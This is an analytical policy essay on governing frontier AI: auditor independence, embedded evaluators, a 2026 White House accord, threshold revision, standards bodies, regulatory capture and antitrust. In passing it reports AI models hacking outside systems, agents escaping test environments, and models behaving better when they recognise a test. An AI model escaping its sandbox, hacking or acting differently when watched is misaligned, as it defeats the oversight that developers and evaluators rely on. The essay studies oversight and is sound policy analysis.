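Zhu also found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to a little under half. Language models did much of the classification, and nobody else independently repeated Zhu's judgements. The models' classifications often differed on whether a company had identified a change fully or only partly, so the 30% is more reliable than the 64%.

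California already requires large developers to publish a significantly modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days, and companies that sign the EU code must record how and why they changed theirs. But a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes that companies list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. They could do most of this with almost no work by marking up a copy of the old text.

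### Should the standard fix the method, the result or the process?

Coglianese and Lazer distinguish three kinds of rule. A rule can require a particular method ("train the model to refuse hacking requests using this technique"), a result ("add no more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack") or a management process ("identify the ways your model could help attackers, plan how to prevent them, and check that the plan works").

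Rules that prescribe a method are the easiest to check, but AI methods go out of date quickly, and such rules would make a company keep using an old technique after someone found a better one. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* argues that regulators will almost certainly never have the capacity to prescribe how companies should design and train their systems.

Rules that require a particular result leave companies free to improve their methods, but somebody has to measure the result. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare general-purpose AI to a Swiss army knife because nobody can list all its uses in advance. They doubt that such rules or lawsuits can deal with its risks, which are varied and hard to monitor. For catastrophes, measuring the result would also come too late to prevent the harm.

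That leaves process rules, which Coglianese and Lazer think work best when companies differ widely and regulators can't easily measure results. Frontier AI meets at least the second condition. But people disagree about what good management is, and a company with an excellent plan on paper can still have a dangerous model. Regulators therefore need enough skilled staff to judge whether a company is managing risk well in practice. In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare flexible regulation to a dog's leash, which protects other people only if somebody is holding it.

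The if-then loop combines a process rule with measurable limits that stand in for the result. The main text of a standard could contain the parts that are unlikely to go out of date, such as the duty to stop, the deadlines and the log, with the tests and numbers in an annex that is easier to revise. Schuett and colleagues similarly advise starting with broad principles and adding specific rules over time. They assume that regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. If that is wrong, the standard should have more detailed rules from the start.

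### A board to keep the standard current

Somebody has to revise the annex, and Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent body, the AI Audit Standards Board, to develop and update the methods auditors use. They consider one-off standards "not just insufficient, but actively harmful", because inconsistent and outdated standards accumulate and nobody decides which still apply. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, counted almost 300 AI standards in one database and found it hard to tell whether companies were using them.

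The main argument is that the risks from a model can change quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and create images. In early 2023, programmers built AutoGPT, which combined several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. OpenAI hadn't anticipated this in its tests. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, for instance if people can use it alongside a newly released, better tool for designing biological agents.

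If a standard sets a fixed limit of 25 successful attacks out of 100, a company has little reason to pay for safeguards that would allow only 5. Public safety test questions can also end up in a model's training data, so that the model learns the answers. A board could tighten the limit as safeguards improved and replace tests that had leaked.

Other industries have bodies that do similar work. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, issues guidance when new questions arise, and the US workplace safety regulator publishes letters explaining how its rules apply to new cases. Regulators can also respond to accidents. In 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered nuclear plants to prepare to keep their reactors cool during a long loss of power. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX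 in 2019 after two crashes, and let it fly again 20 months later with new flight-control software.

Manheim and colleagues probably go too far in calling standards harmful. They accept that their own board would have to set minimum rules, and an imperfect limit on jailbreaks is better than telling companies to act "as appropriate". Their objections apply mainly to standards that nobody maintains. They also admit that a board wouldn't by itself stop the industry from capturing the process. Frequent revision can also waste work, since a company may spend months building safeguards for a test that the board then replaces.

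### Wrong thresholds and movable thresholds

Fixed thresholds will sometimes stop harmless work. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 9 of them but also flags 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Two thirds of the flagged models would then be harmless. Their developers would lose time and money, and the public would lose any benefits the models would have brought. Gupta argues more generally that narrow, strict standards may stifle innovation, although broad ones may be less effective.

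The risk of flagging harmless models is a good reason for the first threshold to trigger safeguards and better tests rather than a ban. A company with a harmless model could then clear it with stronger evidence. The risk is also a reason to correct thresholds that flag too many harmless models.

If companies can revise thresholds themselves, they have a reason to do so whenever one gets in their way. If rewriting a policy would cost a company $5 million in bad publicity, the policy gives it a financial reason to accept only delays that cost less than that. Faced with a $100 million delay, the company would save $95 million by rewriting the policy. It may believe that the old threshold was wrong, and it may be right, but it would have the same incentive to change a threshold that was sound.

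Both problems become more manageable if an outside body, rather than the company, decides whether to change a threshold. A company that thought a threshold was mistaken would submit its evidence to that body, and the threshold would still apply until the body ruled. The body would publish its reasons and apply any change to every company, so no company could get a private exemption just before a launch. It could tighten a threshold immediately after a serious incident but take longer to loosen one. It would need a deadline for its rulings, perhaps 30 days, because a slow decision could hold up a harmless model for months.

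An outside body would often know less about a model than the company that built it, and would have to rely partly on the company's own tests. Aviation had this problem too. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the safety assessment on its behalf.

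## Who should check a company's claims, and who should pay them?

Someone other than the company should choose the people who check it, and their pay shouldn't depend on what they find. In an experiment with polluting factories in India, auditors told the truth far more often when the factories no longer chose or paid them. Frontier AI companies have begun to use outside evaluators, but each company still picks its own and agrees the terms with them.

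### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting but declined to sign, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The signatories promised four layers of checks, which Mascellino lists:

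1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It also makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

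The internal team may be new at some of the companies, since Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all scored zero for internal audit when SaferAI graded their safety frameworks. But executives can overrule their own staff. Basu notes a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

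The accord is only "morally binding" and carries no penalties. It had no timetable when the companies signed it, but Stan reports that they have since accepted a December deadline for hiring auditors and January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Trump also promised to name an overseer and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 4 October he named four officials to a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has no budget and no legal authority. By mid-October it was telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take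 responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

One of the four, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which does have legal powers. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. The investigation may put more pressure on the companies than the accord does. An official who oversees the accord is therefore also investigating METR, one of the few organisations able to do the outside checks.

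David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. The companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they agreed to. Two signatories didn't present the accord as enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start", and Duball quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saying much the same.

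Trump defended self-policing by saying that AI models are so complex that it is hard for an outsider to "get into" them. That is a reason to want expert auditors, but it doesn't determine who should choose them. Under the accord, each company finds its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board.

### Factories that paid their own auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to get a yearly pollution audit from an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, and the report went to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect the plant to hire someone else the next year.

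Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups and followed them for two years. Plants in one group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
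- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution properly.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of the plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit.

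Some auditors worked for plants in both groups in the same year, and they reported more honestly about the plants that weren't paying them. So the improvement can't simply have come from finding more honest auditors.

The plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

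The experiment doesn't show which change did the most good, because the researchers introduced the first three together. Randomly assigned auditors might have been independent but lazy if nobody had re-checked their work. Re-checks might have caught false readings, but without central payment, auditors might still have had a reason to report them.

### What carries over to AI

The incentive is the same in both industries, but it may be stronger in AI because there are so few clients. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one factory as a client could look for work at hundreds of others. An evaluator with five equally large AI clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

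AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a body outside their control could use it to assign and pay evaluators. A second evaluator could then repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model. Even a small sample would deter falsification. If an evaluator falsified ten results and each test had a 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that at least one of the ten would be repeated is 89%.

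Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy in AI evaluation. Two engineers with working instruments should get about the same reading from a chimney, so a large difference suggests that one of them is lying or careless. But two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about how much a model would help someone attack an electricity supplier. Re-checks could therefore catch false test scores more easily than they could catch lenient judgements, and paying evaluators for accuracy would require a correct answer to compare theirs with.

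Random assignment also works better when many auditors can do the same job. A group that specialises in biological weapons can't easily take over a study of whether a model deceives its developer. The body assigning auditors might have to choose by expertise first, and at random only when several groups are qualified.

The factories also had a legal limit to meet and a regulator that could punish them. More honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them. An honest report on an AI model may have less effect if only the company's board has to read it.

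### Licensing private verifiers

Several American proposals would have government-licensed private organisations certify AI developers. The government would choose the outcomes, and these independent verification organisations would compete to check whether companies achieved them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Fathom, a non-profit, has turned a version by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation.

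Supporters of private verification share the usual doubts about legislators' expertise and fixed rules. They expect verifiers to do better because verifiers would be closer to the technology and competition would push them to improve their methods.

Connecticut has gone furthest, with an AI law passed in spring 2026 that creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate will help a company defend itself in court but won't fully protect it from liability. A California bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from liability claims, but it failed this session. In the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.

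AI Frontiers' essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that under these plans developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Competition could then reward leniency. Suppose that four verifiers are strict and the fifth passes almost everyone. A company that wants a certificate quickly will go to the fifth, and the other four will see that being strict lost them business. Connecticut could keep the pilot and reduce this problem by assigning companies to verifiers itself and re-checking some of the verifiers' work.

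A licence does give the state some control, since the state can revoke it if a verifier passes dangerous models. But the state might learn that the models were dangerous only after an accident, by which time the verifier could have collected several years of fees.

The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a stronger reason to check carefully than a verifier that loses only its reputation, even though the developer chooses the insurer and pays the premium. But this incentive extends only to the policy limit, just as a company's own fear of losses extends only to what it owns.

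### Paying inspectors to be vigilant

A government that paid the inspectors itself would still have to decide what to pay them for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that rewarding inspectors for every unsafe company they catch would backfire.

In their mathematical model, a private inspector first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. AI companies see the decision and then choose how careful to be. Good inspection makes a difference when companies are careful only if they expect a good inspector to catch carelessness, but not when they would be careful anyway or reckless whatever the inspector did.

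Suppose a thorough inspection costs $1 million more than a cursory one, a cursory inspector never catches a company misbehaving, and companies behave well whenever the inspector is thorough. The table uses these invented numbers to show the inspector's gain or loss for each company inspected, in millions of dollars.

| How the government pays | Thorough inspector | Cursory inspector |
|---|---|---|
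| Flat fee of $2 million | +1 | +2 |
| Bounty of $5 million for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Fee of $2 million, lost if the inspector misses unsafe conduct | +1 | 0 |

An inspector paid a flat fee saves money by inspecting less thoroughly. If the inspector is instead paid a bounty for catching violations, thorough inspection deters them and leaves no bounties to earn. Only the third arrangement, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant incentive", makes thorough inspection more profitable than cursory inspection.

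In the last row, the government is assumed to always discover what an inspector missed. If it does so with probability *q*, the cursory inspector earns 2(1 − *q*) on average, and being thorough pays better only when *q* is above 50%. So the government still needs people who can judge an AI company for themselves. In Gujarat the returning engineers did this checking, but the model doesn't cover how anyone would do it for rare catastrophes.

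Bova and colleagues also warn against paying inspectors too generously, because they would then slow down companies whose models pose little risk. Their results come from simulated markets of 50 inspectors and 50 companies, in which the government can force every company to use an inspector. A market with six large companies could behave differently, particularly if inspectors got most of their work from two or three of them.

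### What an evaluator needs to see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release, often through the same kind of connection customers use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives three reasons why this isn't enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst dangers could arise long before release, while only the company's staff are using the model. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo also argues that testing the final version couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier.

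Apollo would get some of the resulting work, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the example is good, because the breach happened during testing, so a check just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

Evaluators can learn a lot from documents and conversations. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it unpublished internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. This let METR examine the company's reasoning as well as its model. But an evaluator who relies on what the company sends can't easily discover documents the company left out.

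Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access much like an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they begin by examining how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. The evaluators should assess the company continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to raise urgent problems.

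Access on this scale creates a security risk, since a spy or thief could target the evaluator instead of the company. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. GovAI argues that embedding evaluators in the company can help, because it allows access under stronger security controls. An evaluator working inside the company doesn't need to take a copy of the model away.

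### Terms for evaluators inside companies

In September 2026, after the heads of several frontier companies had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and several people who run evaluation organisations. They set five conditions:

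- Evaluators control what they write. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. The company may remove only sensitive details, within a time limit.
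- The company can't retaliate against an unflattering report, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding will survive one.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' data needs protection.

Anthropic was the first to announce an arrangement after the accord, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). The company gives employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. The update also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

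METR fits that description fairly well. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it has other sources of money. Accenture is a more doubtful choice because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. That looks like the kind of other business that the Forum's first condition rules out.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, written for the legal website Just Security, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that even an evaluator who takes no money from a company depends on it for access. METR can't study an unreleased model if Anthropic stops giving it access, and no law requires Anthropic to continue. Assigning evaluators at random wouldn't help with this unless the company also had to give access to whoever was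 assigned.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to make the agreements. But Sam Altman had pledged employee-level access in September, and Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of that. OpenAI gives each group access to some internal resources, according to what it thinks the assessment needs.

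Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for working against their developer, that demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Specific claims like these are easier to check than a general statement that a model is safe. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach, but warns that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

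Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't request removals just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. A stricter rule covers conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish anything based on what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI if an employee is mistaken, but it could also keep true and important information out of the report.

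METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but this first assessment won't cover OpenAI's other runs.

Goodfire, which analyses what goes on inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers to help them improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing.

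On the whole, the companies have chosen more credible evaluators than one might expect from the Gujarat experiment. They probably did so to protect their reputations, since people interested in AI safety were watching the first appointments and would have ridiculed the choice of a compliant auditor. The harder test will come when a company must decide whether to renew its agreement with an evaluator that has published something damaging.

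### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence that outside findings change anything. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models.

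Most of these findings weren't alarming, but the researchers classified 211 as evidence of a possible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. The researchers then checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had said the finding prompted it.

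The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments did little more. The researchers found some sign that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have ignored fewer warnings than the 86% suggests, since a company can fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce the fix without saying who found the flaw. It may also have a decent reason for silence, because a detailed description of a repaired weakness can help people look for similar ones. Some findings may have concerned models the company was about to replace. As with the White House commitments, the low score partly measures how little companies publish.

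Even so, this result counts against the idea that outside testing will improve safety by itself. If companies routinely acted on these findings, they could have gained good publicity by saying so. When a company doesn't announce its fixes, outsiders can't tell whether it made any.

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI needs similar formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. A simple version would give a company 30 days to answer each serious finding in writing, by reporting a fix, explaining why it disagreed or openly accepting the risk. The evaluator would then test any fix and publish the result.

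At the moment, a company can get credit for inviting evaluators in, even if it ignores their advice. Ignoring it would look worse if the evaluators' reports listed every finding the company hadn't answered.

### What government testers can add

Some tests need information that private evaluators can't have. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details are correct and which are missing, and much of that knowledge is classified. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists US government resources that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in defending against such weapons, and secure computing environments.

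OpenAI published this blueprint on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, remarks that a frontier developer offered a full framework while the US government was still looking for an approach. A company would likely favour the kind of oversight it has designed, but OpenAI is right about the weapons expertise.

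Government testers don't need to keep an AI company as a client, and they don't have to cost taxpayers much. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants and recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates. These companies pay, much as the plants in Gujarat might have paid into the central fund, but they can't choose a more lenient inspector or withhold the fee after a bad report.

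But governments have their own interests. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and he describes its development as a race with China that will have a winner and a loser. An official working for him may find it awkward to recommend delaying an American model. A government could also be too hard on a company it dislikes. Testers would therefore need some protection from ministers as well as from companies, such as fixed terms and a duty to publish their methods.

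The United States, by contrast, has not published its voluntary framework of August 2026 for reviewing frontier models before launch, so outsiders can't tell which dangers the government tests for, how much time it has for testing, or whether a bad result would delay a launch.

Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing the questions in a test on nerve agents could help someone make a nerve agent, and could also let developers train their models to pass. But the government could publish the list of risks it tests for, how long its testers had with each model, and whether the company changed anything afterwards, without helping anyone build a weapon.

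## Who should write the standard, and what would make it bind?

A public authority should decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears most of it. A technical body can then write the tests. Companies can fund that body and lend it experts, as long as they don't control its board. The standard will bind companies only if a law requires them to follow it and breaking the law costs more than complying. The European Union's fines are large enough on paper, but those in California and New York aren't, and Congress hasn't passed a federal law.

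### Europe's standards committee

The EU relies on two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write most of the standards for its AI Act. National standards bodies send experts to the two organisations' joint committee, JTC 21. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, observes that the EU has handed this work to private bodies whose members come mostly from industry. Campaign groups can take part, but few can spare an engineer for several years of meetings.

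In 2023 the European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by April 2025. The committee writing them missed that date. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for the committee, later shortened their procedures, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Companies were due to start following the high-risk rules in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

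So a company that dislikes a rule can benefit from a slow committee, whatever the standard eventually requires. This doesn't show that companies caused the delay, because experts from dozens of countries would need a long time to agree on the details of such a new technology even if none of them worked for a company.

These standards also cover particular uses of AI rather than frontier models. The EU has a Code of Practice for those models. The EU's AI Office appointed independent experts, who drafted the code in about ten months after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. They were probably faster because they didn't need the companies' agreement.

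### A government agency

An agency answers to elected politicians, so it is better suited than an industry committee to decide how much risk to accept, but it may be worse at writing the tests. Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, points out that much of the necessary knowledge is secret or in the heads of company staff. Government pay scales and hiring rules make it hard to recruit those people.

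Funding is another difficulty, because an American agency usually depends on Congress for its yearly budget, and testing frontier models takes expensive computing power. Fees on the companies could solve this, as they do for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a body that industry pays for and the federal government oversees. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

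Thomas describes FINRA, which every brokerage firm must join to trade. Fees from its more than 3,000 members give it a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees it. FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC must approve them and requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes go out for public comment first and often take a few months. FINRA can fine a broker, suspend it or ban it for life, and the broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

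Hassabis's version would test models for dangerous abilities, such as in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could hand over its model two days before launch and still count as taking part. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its release in the United States. Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that the tests were ready, and companies might keep finding reasons to improve them first.

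Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it "thoughtful". The Trump administration was considering something similar. According to Faegre Drinker, Bloomberg reported in July that the Treasury Secretary had helped develop a proposal for a regulator like FINRA that would report to the SEC.

Thomas, writing three months before Hassabis, wanted membership to be compulsory from the start. Under this plan, Congress would create an agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, as the body that writes the rules. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests. If the results were poor, it would have to improve the safeguards or withhold the model. The Forum could suspend a model that a company released anyway,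 and the agency could go to court if the Forum did nothing.

Compulsory membership would also change the race to release. In the earlier example, a company that tested properly while its rival rushed earned $20 million instead of $60 million. If both had to test, neither would be at a disadvantage for testing properly.

### The companies' plan without a supervisor

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

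The companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. Other technology companies had opposed it. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea.

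*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article by 李, reports that the new body might support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. The planners hadn't decided whether it would test models itself. Some doubted that the government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the resources to keep up. The planners didn't expect the new body to assess Meta or most developers of open models at first.

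| | Hassabis's proposal | Thomas's proposal | The three companies' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary at first | Compulsory | Undecided |
| Government supervisor | Yes | Yes, with the final say on rules and penalties | None |
| Power to stop a release | Later, once the tests have proved reliable | From the start | Not specified |

The companies' plan has the features that made Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, ineffective at reducing pollution. A company could presumably leave if it disliked a ruling, and no regulator would intervene. The plan is still better than nothing, since common rules for reporting incidents would let outsiders compare companies. Congress could also give the body legal powers later.

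### How an industry captures a standard

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. This doesn't require corruption. Suppose that six companies' safeguards let through 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 of every 100 jailbreak attempts, and that each company votes only for a limit it already meets. If all six must agree, the strictest limit they can pass is 40. If a majority is enough, it is 20, because four companies meet that limit and only three meet a limit of 15.

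A captured standard can also be too strict. The company that lets through only 5 might push for a limit of 5 because that limit would shut out all its rivals.

FINRA's history includes failures of this sort. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The dealers belonged to the self-regulatory body that later became part of FINRA. The SEC responded by requiring a more diverse board, with seats for the public. Thomas argues that a new body for AI could learn from such scandals.

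It could be hard to find enough independent people, though. Thomas would give every member company a seat on the board. With a dozen members, the board would need 13 outside directors to outvote them, and few people understand frontier AI well without having worked for one of the companies or taken their money. The reported shortlist of scientific advisers for the three companies' body included the founder of METR, which evaluates models for two of the three, and a board member of OpenAI's charitable foundation, though the planners hadn't yet approached everyone on their lists. If METR's founder joined, the head of an auditor would be advising the body that certifies auditors.

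Thomas replies that every kind of regulation is open to capture, including the present arrangement, in which technology companies lobby politicians in private. A formal body would at least make them argue in public, though they could still lobby the supervising agency or the White House. The risk of capture is the strongest reason for a public authority to set the risk tolerance. If a regulator set the limit of 20, companies on the technical committee could argue about how to count a jailbreak but couldn't vote to raise the limit to 40.

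### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Competitors who agree to hold back a product can be breaking the law even if their reasons are good. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), reported that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. However, public statements by several chief executives may not amount to an agreement.

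Agreements between competitors to delay releases are suspect under American antitrust law, because a cartel could also claim to be acting for safety. If four companies agree to each delay a model by six months, customers wait longer and the companies save the cost of competing. A judge would struggle to tell whether they delayed for safety or for profit.

A company that delays a model on its own, as Anthropic did in November, faces little antitrust risk. Sharing test methods is probably fairly safe too. The risk grows when companies decide together when anyone may release a model, and two current proposals involve something close to this. The body Hassabis has proposed could coordinate a slowdown among its members. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Musk has suggested leading companies test each other's models before release. A rival would have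 reason to test thoroughly, but it would also profit from any delay.

A statute can remove most of the antitrust problem. Thomas notes that FINRA coordinates thousands of competing firms without antitrust liability because Congress built it into law and the SEC supervises it. The three companies' private body would have no such protection, so it would be most vulnerable to antitrust claims when imposing its most useful penalty, stopping a member from releasing a dangerous model.

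Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that safety work needn't wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption, and most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results, but it is less likely to protect a joint pause, because private customers can sue regardless of what regulators advise.

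### How European law gives a standard force

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants companies to be legally required to fix the problems that testers find.

The EU gives standards force less directly. Suppose a law requires a system to be "accurate", and an official standard specifies a test and a pass mark. If a company meets the standard, regulators must presume that it has obeyed that part of the law, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then prove in some other way that its system is accurate. Most companies would rather take the test, so a voluntary standard can have nearly the force of law, which makes it more important who writes it.

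Until there is an official standard for frontier models, a company can point to the Code of Practice to show that it is meeting its duties, but this doesn't give it the full legal presumption of compliance that a standard would. Meta, which refused to sign the code in 2025, still has to obey the Act and must find its own way of showing that it does.

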